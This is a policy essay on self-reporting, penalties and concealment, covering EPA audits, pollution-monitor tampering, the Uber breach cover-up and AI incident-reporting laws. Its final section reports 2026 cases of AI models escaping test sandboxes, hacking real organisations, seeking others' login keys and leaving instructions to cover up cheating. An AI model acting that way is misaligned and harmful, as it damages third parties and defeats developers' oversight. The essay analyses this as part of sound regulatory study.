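Pfaff and Sanchirico question whether disclosure is needed. A company that audits itself, finds a leak and repairs it without telling EPA has arguably achieved the policy's goal. This is reasonable for a leak at one factory, but less so when other companies use the same equipment and would learn from the report.

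### Do companies that disclose improve?

The EPA hopes that a company that discloses one violation has started to police itself more broadly. Toffel and Short tested this on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. In their 2007 draft, facilities that disclosed had fewer violations afterwards, and regulators inspected them less, especially if their records were already good.

The two results are hard to separate. Inspectors who visit a facility less often, or who think well of it, will find fewer violations whether or not it has improved. A later draft, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), also counts abnormal events, such as accidents, that released toxic pollution, a measure that depends less on inspectors. These events declined on average at facilities that had committed to policing themselves. The decline was clear at those with clean records, but there was no evidence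 of one at those with a history of violations. Inspectors likewise reduced their scrutiny only at the facilities with clean records.

So the companies that improved were mostly those that least needed to. Managers who had already decided to take pollution seriously might both disclose more and have fewer accidents, in which case disclosure did not cause the improvement. Still, if a clean record and a voluntary disclosure together predict fewer accidents, a regulator with few inspectors can safely send them to other companies.

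Toffel and Short explain why disclosure might carry this information. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if it is too hard for the bad ones to copy, and they argue that most voluntary programmes require too little of members for membership to mean anything. A company risks more by admitting a violation than by signing a code of conduct. A regulator that waives more of the penalty receives more disclosures, but it also makes it easier for a careless company to gain a good reputation by reporting a few missing forms.

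The same two researchers later compared close surveillance with explicit threats in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which covers US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were again less likely to follow through.

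Together with the steel-mill letters, this suggests that threats can lead companies to disclose violations without improving their compliance much. A plant manager who receives such a letter may hire an auditor, report a few violations and return to old habits once the danger has passed. Frequent inspections seem to increase disclosure and improve compliance. The finding supports the view that certainty matters more than severity, and it partly supports Dekker's view that people who feel threatened do less to fix the problem. However, EPA may have threatened industries that already had worse compliance, which would make the threats look less effective than they were.

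### State laws on privilege and immunity

Many companies thought the Audit Policy was too weak because it only guides EPA's staff and gives companies no enforceable right to a reduced penalty. After cases like that of Coors, a brewer that Colorado penalised for violations the company had found itself, states began passing laws that protected companies more strongly. Some created an audit privilege, which keeps a company's audit report out of court and administrative proceedings. Others gave immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects. The Texas law gives immunity from state administrative and civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*. EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back the enforcement powers it had delegated to those states.

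*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) measures how the laws affected pollution. It follows 93 industries in the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, using the toxic releases that facilities report to EPA each year. It compares each industry in each state before and after the law changed, adjusting for nationwide changes in each year. One version of the model also accounts for the previous year's releases.

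| State law | Estimated change in toxic releases | Same, allowing for the previous year's releases |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege for audit reports | −15.7% | −8.1% |
| Complete immunity for reported violations | +11.7% | +4.5% |
| Reduced penalties, small businesses only | −8.7% | −11% |

Pollution fell when the law protected the documents companies produced in looking for violations, presumably because more companies looked. This supports Arlen's worry that companies avoid looking because the search produces evidence against them. The immunity estimate supports the opposing worry that a company that knows it can confess without penalty has less reason to prevent the violation. Similarly, in Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory, students who could disclose for a small penalty had more accidents. Reducing penalties, as the federal policy does, was associated with lower pollution in every version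 of the statistical model, though the effect was not always statistically significant. It was larger where only small businesses qualified than where all businesses did. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), the published version, kept the findings on privilege and sweeping immunity.

Twenty of the 22 states with immunity also had privilege. If the two effects simply add up, a state with both had about 4 percent less toxic pollution than a state with neither, so the results do not show that states with immunity ended up more polluted. The two effects are also hard to separate, because only six states had one protection without the other. The separate estimates depend on those states and on any that passed the two laws in different years.

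The immunity result is also uncertain because companies report their own releases. If immunity made them less afraid to report accurate figures, recorded releases would rise even if actual pollution did not. Guerrero and Innes interpret the increase as more pollution, and they may be right, but air monitor measurements would be more convincing.

Studies of violations have had similar results. In an earlier paper on hazardous-waste rules, Stafford found no significant evidence that the federal Audit Policy had changed overall compliance, but some evidence that state laws and policies had reduced violations. According to Guerrero and Innes, she found in another paper that self-policing policies generally made disclosure more likely. State protections therefore seem to increase disclosure, and protecting the documents seems less risky than forgiving everything.

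### Newer offers of leniency

The US Justice Department makes a comparable offer to companies that uncover crimes, mainly fraud and bribery. Its Criminal Division revised the terms in May 2025. Prosecutors now decline to charge a company that reports misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or repeated offences. Previously, such a company had only a presumption that it would not be charged. The company must still hand over what it gained from the offence. One that comes forward in good faith but narrowly misses the conditions can get an agreement not to prosecute and 75 percent off its fine.

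The change makes the reward more predictable, which Hammond thought essential to the cartel programme. Like EPA, the department waives the punishment but still recovers the economic benefit of the violation, and it promises the least to companies with the worst violations to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico's formula therefore applies here too. A company that made $50 million from bribes and expects never to be caught has little reason to disclose them if it must hand the money back.

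The number of companies that prosecutors decline to charge isn't enough to judge whether the offer works. As in the cartel programme, it doesn't distinguish companies that reported because a whistleblower was about to from companies that nobody would ever have caught. A useful count would record what prosecutors knew when each company came forward.

EPA has moved towards gentler enforcement. Its December 2025 memo, *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, tells staff to make timely compliance the primary aim of every inspection and enforcement case, and encourages self-reporting and voluntary audits. But *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, points out that the memo adds no audit privilege and does not change the penalty policies, so it gives companies little new reason to audit themselves.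 *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that some analysts fear leniency towards violators.

The memo allows a test of the two main positions. If fear of punishment suppresses reports, a friendlier agency should receive more disclosures. If companies disclose because they expect inspectors, as Short and Toffel found, disclosures should fall wherever companies conclude that EPA is now less likely to catch or fine them. Researchers would have to exclude the chemical-reporting forms that the portal closes automatically and count only disclosures of emissions and permit violations. Those were so rare in the early years that even a few dozen more would be noticeable.

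## Can mandated monitoring, audits and whistleblower rules defeat concealment?

Companies that used EPA's Audit Policy mostly disclosed missing paperwork and kept quiet about emissions. A lawmaker could conclude that governments should stop relying on companies to report themselves. A company cannot easily hide an incident if the law requires it to keep records, run monitors, admit outside auditors and let its staff talk freely to the regulator. Heavy penalties would then make work safer without reducing what the regulator learns.

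Mandated monitoring, audits and whistleblower rules raise a serious objection to the view that harsh punishment leads people to hide incidents, because that view assumes they can choose to stay silent. Under the reporting condition, a company would save nothing by hiding an incident if detection were certain, however large the fine. The objection therefore depends on how close real controls come to certain detection. Some of the best evidence concerns pollution, because researchers can compare what a city or factory recorded with a measurement it did not control.

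### Monitors that report automatically

Chinese cities once reported their own air quality. Lin Yang (2026), in slides discussing *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, cites research showing that the reported readings bunched at the cutoff for a "blue sky day", much as provinces' reported deaths clustered just under their ceilings. The central government built a network of about 1,500 automated monitoring stations in 367 cities between 2013 and 2015.

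*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings just before and just after cities switched to automated monitoring, which they did on different days. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 percent at once and stayed up. Installing a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so the earlier figures must have been too low, and the government learned this without anyone admitting it. If the automated readings were accurate, a city with a true level of 100 had been reporting about 74. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

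However, officials can influence what a monitor measures. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin et al., 2024) found that local governments concentrated their efforts near the automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. The readings were accurate but no longer represented the whole city.

*Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, from the University of Chicago, describes a similar problem with river monitoring in China. From 2003, readings from several hundred water stations helped determine officials' promotions. Because a station only detects pollution from upstream, officials had a reason to be strict with factories just upstream and to neglect those downstream, which continued to pollute.

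Monitors can also miss the most polluted days. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a 2013 traffic jam. The monitor took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The pattern alone cannot prove intent, because equipment might fail more often in the weather that brings alerts.

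A government can respond by putting someone else in control of the monitors. In late 2016, China transferred its monitoring stations from local governments to six firms selected by the central government. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then gave more contracts to the firm monitoring them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent, according to the team's slides.

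According to Yang's summary, pollution readings on the ground fell after these contracts, but satellite measurements did not change. Enforcement actions against factories within 15 kilometres of a station fell, while those against factories 30 to 45 kilometres away rose. The effects came mainly from cities whose officials were still young enough for promotion. Fisman and his co-authors estimate that collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's pollution improvements in the affected cities. Anything above 100 percent would mean the reform left those cities worse off.

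Yang doubts that the evidence proves collusion. Each satellite reading is an average over a square about 10 kilometres wide. If a city moved its polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the station's readings would fall while the satellite average stayed the same, which is the pattern tampering would produce. Cities also run their own monitors, and for convenience they may hire the firm that already operates the national ones. The contracts were small, and a firm that colluded risked losing its much larger business with the central government.

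People in at least one city, Linfen, did tamper with the monitoring equipment. In 2018 they blocked sampling inlets, sprayed water on sensors, aimed electric fans at the equipment and switched it off and on at night, which cut the readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm. A former director received two years in prison, and the firm lost its qualification.

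Even if Fisman and his co-authors are right, outsourcing made cheating more expensive. Yang points out that local bureaus used to change readings for free, whereas after the reform a city had to pay for a contract.

### Auditors the company does not choose

A factory that hires its own auditor has more direct influence over that auditor than a city has over a monitor to whom it gives extra work. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to pay for a yearly outside audit. The auditors visit three times, measure the plant's pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. The state can cut off water and electricity to a plant that submits no audit, strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports, and fine or close a plant whose audit shows a violation.

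*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system in which hardly anybody believed the reports. Auditors risked losing clients if they reported honestly, so they had reason to give them good results. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200), less than a real audit would cost, so some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator assumed that the reports were false and barely reviewed them, which left auditors with very little to fear from lying.

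The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Each reading had a 20 percent chance of an unannounced check, in which an independent team measured the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks.
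- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were.

Late in the second year, the independent team also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares its readings with the auditors'. The shares are approximate because they are sums of the study's regression estimates.

| | Readings within the legal limit | Readings just within it (75–100% of the limit) |
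|---|---|---|
| Old system, independent check | 56% | 10% |
| Old system, auditor's report | 85% | 37% |
| New system, independent check | 62% | 9% |
| New system, auditor's report | 67% | 18% |

Under the old system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, probably because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

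The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. Duflo and colleagues point out that Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. This supports the objection, because the heavy penalties already existed but did little until the regulator could rely on the information.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, so the bonuses probably helped, but there was no comparison group without them.

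These results apply less well to incidents. A chimney that exceeds its emissions limit today will probably still exceed it in two weeks, so a second team can check the first team's work. Once a runaway reaction has ended, auditors can check only the plant's own records. They can easily test whether a safety valve works, but they are much less likely to find out that it once nearly failed.

### Staff who can tell the regulator

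Employees often know about incidents that no instrument recorded and no auditor found. Whistleblower laws try to make it safer or more profitable for them to tell, and some recent AI laws include such rules. How much these laws raise the detection probability depends on how many people know. If n people know about an incident and each has a probability q of telling the regulator, independently of the others, then

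detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of telling | Each has a 5% chance of telling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If a law made each person five times as likely to speak, 50 people would find it very hard to keep a secret, but two people would still have a good chance of keeping one. A large fraud or a falsified test programme usually involves many people, while a near miss on a night shift may involve one operator and a supervisor.

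The formula is probably too optimistic for large groups, because colleagues who share loyalties, managers and lawyers do not decide independently. At Cruise, 77 employees were in the channel where the engineer posted about the dragging. If each had independently had a 5 percent chance of making sure that regulators had a clear account, somebody would almost certainly have done so, yet the company's first reports left out the dragging. Some employees may have assumed that someone else had mentioned it, or that regulators had seen it in the video.

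Governments can raise q by paying for information. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. This reverses part of the argument about severity, because a harsher penalty gives employees more reason to speak. If a company's fine doubles from $10 million to $20 million, the smallest reward doubles from $1 million to $2 million. Such rewards work best for violations that bring large fines. Reporting a near miss that brings no fine would earn nothing, and an engineer who spots a developing problem might earn more by waiting until it becomes serious.

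Laws against retaliation cover smaller cases too, but usually help only after the employer has acted. Karl Hansen, a former security employee at Tesla, alleged that the company illegally fired him after he reported misconduct to management and the securities regulator. A divided federal appeals court panel ruled against him, finding that arbitration had already resolved the underlying issues, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Skip Ex-Worker Whistleblower Claim Against Tesla, Musk* (2025). One case cannot show how often such claims fail, or whether Hansen's was justified, but an employee deciding whether to speak up has to consider that a claim might take years and fail.

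Protected channels can also hurt people who usually report their own mistakes. An anonymous tip led to the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had already told her hospital about her fatal error. A channel that lets an engineer expose a company's cover-up also lets a colleague report a nurse. A nurse who could be prosecuted has a reason to tell fewer colleagues, which lowers n.

### The Uber cover-up

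A legislature can also punish concealment itself. The best-known recent American case involved Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. A hacker had found a login key in publicly posted code and downloaded information about tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan presented Uber's security programme to FTC staff and testified about how the company encrypted its data.

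In October 2016 hackers found the same kind of key in Uber's private code and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and other staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that the data were encrypted, although the breach had shown that some were not.

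The secret lasted more than a year. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. A group of employees had known about it and kept quiet, so its disclosure owed more to the luck of getting a new boss with no part in the cover-up than to any system designed to expose it.

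A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. Obstruction carries up to five years in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

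Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find that he personally had a duty to tell the FTC. The appeals court did not decide whether he was right. Uber had such a duty, and the court reasoned that if the jury found he had withheld information to influence the investigation, it must also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty. The court also rejected his argument that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact.

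The case comes close to a pure concealment penalty, because it punished Sullivan for what he did after the breach. A security officer who reports a breach promptly and truthfully has no reason to fear the same charges. But this obstruction charge requires a pending government proceeding, and misprision requires a felony, which in this case was the hacking. A company that hides an accident may therefore commit neither offence if nobody is investigating the accident and it involved no felony. Other laws may require the company to report, but legislators or regulators have to write that duty for each industry.

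Security officers could have drawn different lessons from the case. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) described it as the first time the government had charged a corporate official over the handling of a hack, and reported that it had raised questions about how companies would handle breaches. Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed a brief in the appeal. Their brief shows that the profession was paying attention, but not whether its members now disclose breaches sooner.

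The facts of the case give security officers good reason to disclose breaches. But they might, like many nurses after the Vaught verdict, remember only the conviction and leave decisions to lawyers or write less down. Researchers could test this with breaches that outsiders discovered, such as when stolen data turned up for sale. They could compare how often the company had already known about and reported the breach, before and after the conviction. A rise would suggest that the conviction encouraged disclosure.

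### What the controls miss

Dekker and Hudson could reply that each control covers only what its designers thought of. Heavier penalties give companies more reason to exploit the gaps. Chinese officials whose promotions depended on readings from a water-quality station had reason to control pollution upstream of it but not downstream. A company facing a huge fine for one kind of recorded failure will work hard to prevent it, but may also move the risk somewhere that nobody measures. When a technology is new, regulators may not know what to measure, and they need people who notice something odd to tell them.

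Companies can also use mandated documents to defend themselves. Gujarat's regulator received audit reports that satisfied the rules but contained false readings. At Uber, the non-disclosure agreement and the bug bounty payment made a breach look like responsible security research on paper. In South Korea, lawyers and safety officers worried about "paper compliance" after executives became criminally liable. A company whose lawyers write its documents with a future trial in mind can easily satisfy a regulator that checks whether it has the right ones. Back-checks would help, as they did in Gujarat, but only if inspectors compare the documents with evidence from outside the company.

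Recordings also don't show why people acted as they did. A radar recording of the 1998 Schiphol incident could show where the towed aircraft was, but not why the trainee controller thought the runway was clear. Investigators needed that explanation to recommend changes in the tower. People who expect what they say to help convict them may refuse to explain their actions, as employees did after the Bellingham pipeline explosion, or disable the recorder, as some New Zealand pilots did.

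Mandated controls and voluntary reports can reinforce each other. This seems to have happened when computers began to record American pilots' violations and the pilots reported more dangers of every kind. But those pilots could usually report an unintentional violation without being fined, and Denmark's duty to report also comes with immunity. The American result therefore supports monitoring with leniency, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if a report could have led to prison.

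Whether controls can make up for lost candour depends partly on how many incidents they cover. Let c be the share of incidents that monitors or audits catch regardless of what anyone says, and d the disclosure rate for the rest. The regulator then learns of

share known = c + (1 − c) × d

Suppose controls catch 30 percent of incidents and people disclose half of the rest. The regulator then learns of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. If a harsh law cuts the disclosure rate to 20 percent, the regulator learns of only 44 percent. Controls would have to catch about 56 percent of all incidents to bring the total back to 65 percent, and the regulator would still get fewer of the candid explanations that come with disclosure.

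Monitoring could defeat concealment where instruments can record the incident, such as emissions from a factory chimney or an aircraft flying too close to another. Concealment would be much harder to defeat in a hospital, where the staff's own reporting and surveillance systems missed about half of all harm events.

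## AI developers: reporting duties, penalties and the disclosures of 2026

An AI developer's computers can record nearly everything a model does during a test, which should make AI incidents easier to detect than medication errors. But a regulator learns of an incident only if someone reads the records and reports it, and the laws that require developers to do so are new and narrow. In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, although probably no law required them to.

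### What developers must report and what they risk

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report, make false statements or break their own framework, but the law sets no fine for the incident itself.

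Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to report the same kinds of incident.

The European Union's *AI Act* allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its rules on the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that provide these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that the duties that would cover a case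 like those of 2026 do not take effect until August 2027.

The California and New York fines are close to pure concealment penalties, because a company can avoid them by reporting. The difficulty is their size. With no penalty for the incident itself, the earlier reporting condition becomes L ≤ p × (S + L), where L is the cost of lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, and S is the fine for hiding the incident. This rearranges to

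L ≤ S × p / (1 − p)

The table shows the largest L at which reporting still saves the company money, assuming that a court would impose the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine for not reporting | Largest L if the detection probability is 0.2 | Largest L if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | $250,000 | $9 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 | $27 million |
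| EU AI Act, for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales | $600 million | $150 million | $5.4 billion |

The state fines therefore matter little to a company that expects a report to bring lawsuits or drive customers away, unless the company is almost sure that the incident will become known anyway.

### Why California moved away from liability

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, focused on making developers liable for harm their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told NBC News that SB 53 was "more focused on transparency". The veto alone may explain the shift from liability to transparency, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) also defended the shift on its merits.

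Some argue that heavier liability would lead AI companies to buy insurance, and that insurers would then have to judge which safeguards work. Insurers tried this with cyberattacks and mostly failed. Few organisations had to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, and most kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. Insurers therefore had little data and relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. They could not always learn from their own claims either, because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it was used in court.

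This supports the view that liability makes companies secretive. But companies stayed silent about cyberattacks where speaking exposed them to lawsuits and silence usually carried no penalty, so this is weaker evidence about liability combined with a duty to report. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument also applies mainly to companies that depend on insurers, and the largest AI developers may be able to bear most losses themselves.

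### An incident the law may not have covered

On July 16, 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agent ran on its models, including an unreleased one, and that they had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face had also gone to the FBI, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its part secret for long.

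Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report anything. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial loss was limited.

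The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception, so the incident arguably meets the condition about tests. It is less clear that the models deceived anyone, because they may have just used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet.

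A company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how dangerous the deception makes it, until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object to making the legal duty to report depend on this information, because reports are supposed to produce it. Even when the duty applies, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

For an incident outside the definition, S is zero and the reporting condition becomes L ≤ p × L. If reporting causes any loss, a company meets this condition only when discovery is certain. SB 53 therefore gave developers no financial reason to disclose such an incident, so the disclosures that followed need another explanation.

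### Disclosures and official responses

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had accessed real organisations' systems, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. According to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, Anthropic had not yet contacted one of the three when Anthropic published its account.

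On August 5, Meta disclosed an intrusion by one of its models. It called the event similar to "previously reported instances with other companies", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

State officials concentrated on OpenAI. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and stop tests that prompt models to carry out complex hacking until it could show that it ran them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activities.

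| Date in 2026 | Company disclosures | Official action towards OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI: its models broke into Hugging Face | – |
| July 30 | Anthropic: three intrusions | – |
| August 3 | – | Letter from 15 attorneys general |
| August 5 | Meta: one intrusion | – |
| August 20 | – | Alabama subpoena |
| September 10 | Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | – |
| September 16 | OpenAI: six more incidents and a new reporting process | – |
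| September 29 | – | California subpoena |
| November 2 | – | News of a Delaware subpoena |
| November 16 | – | California lawsuit |

Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, served a subpoena, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

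In September, OpenAI disclosed cases in which models uploaded files to public websites without asking, looked for other people's login keys and left instructions for covering up cheating. Some of these cases are closer to the deception category than the Hugging Face intrusion is, though it is still hard to say whether they show an increased risk of catastrophe. Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. Staff then decide whether it is ready for disclosure or needs a minor or larger investigation. OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

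This process covers far more than the state laws do, but OpenAI decides which track each case goes on and faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Noticing an incident can take much longer than publishing it. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six incidents to October, about eleven months before the announcement. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, which suggests some of it went unnoticed for months.

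California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and then obstructed his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent report and had notified the affected organisations. It said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

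Bonta relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants each of the two OpenAI entities he has named to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two entities $400,000 together. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. Bonta also wants an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. A developer whose incident becomes public can therefore risk more than the mild fines in SB 53.

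### Alabama's request for names

Alabama's subpoena contains 16 requests. According to The Next Web, the eighth asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, not only the tests connected with Hugging Face. Attorney General Steve Marshall is investigating possible breaches of consumer-protection law, his office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

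Investigators have good reason to want these names, because employees who warned about the tests could testify about what managers knew. The attorneys general had also already demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. But the company has to compile the list, so its lawyers learn who raised concerns even if its managers didn't know. An engineer who reads about the request may raise her next concern in person instead of in writing. She may do this even if she doesn't fear punishment, because she doesn't want a state investigator to contact her.

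The request also creates a legal risk for the company, because a written concern can later show that managers knew about a danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to put fewer concerns in writing. Arlen described the same incentive to limit monitoring. This incentive would be weaker if the law treated a record of concerns as evidence of good safety practice, at least where the company had acted on them.

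The subpoena also required OpenAI to file a notarised affidavit swearing that it had not concealed, withheld or falsified anything. This could encourage honesty, since participants in Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment were somewhat more reluctant to hide an accident when that meant making a false statement.

### How each position reads the episode

People who think punishment suppresses reports can point out that the companies disclosed while the state laws were mild. After OpenAI published its account, Alabama's lawyers cited its blog post in two of their requests. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If Bonta is right that OpenAI withheld details, it may have done so because it expected a lawsuit. It might have given more of the same material to a safety investigator.

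Those who think companies report because they fear being caught can point out that OpenAI came forward after its victim had detected the attack and told the FBI. They can also point out that by mid-September OpenAI had publicly described at most seven of its 80 losses of control, or about 9 percent. These were the Hugging Face intrusion and six other incidents, some of which may not count as losses of control. The public may have known of more, since Bonta lists other attacks that OpenAI or outsiders identified after July, but even 20 would be only a quarter of the total. The redacted messages OpenAI gave Bonta show that it had also told some outside organisations privately about selected incidents. The total of 80 became public only after he had opened a formal investigation.

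Anthropic's disclosure is harder for this side to explain. At least two of the organisations did not know about the intrusions, and SB 53 probably did not require a report. Anthropic might have expected an employee or its testing partner to reveal the intrusions eventually. It might have thought openness would help its reputation, which would make L negative. Or its managers might have felt obliged to tell the organisations whose systems its models had entered.

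Disclosure was probably also less damaging for Anthropic and Meta because OpenAI had disclosed first. Meta's statement compared its case with those of other companies, which OpenAI could not do in July. The first company to disclose a new kind of incident gets most of the attention, and later ones can present theirs as part of an industry-wide problem. If this is right, each developer has a reason to wait for another to disclose first. A law that requires all of them to report at the same time would remove that reason.

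OpenAI's case easily meets the reporting condition, since detection was close to certain. The condition also suggests two incentives that no law provided: a reduced penalty for companies that found and reported hidden intrusions, and a clear penalty for those that kept quiet.

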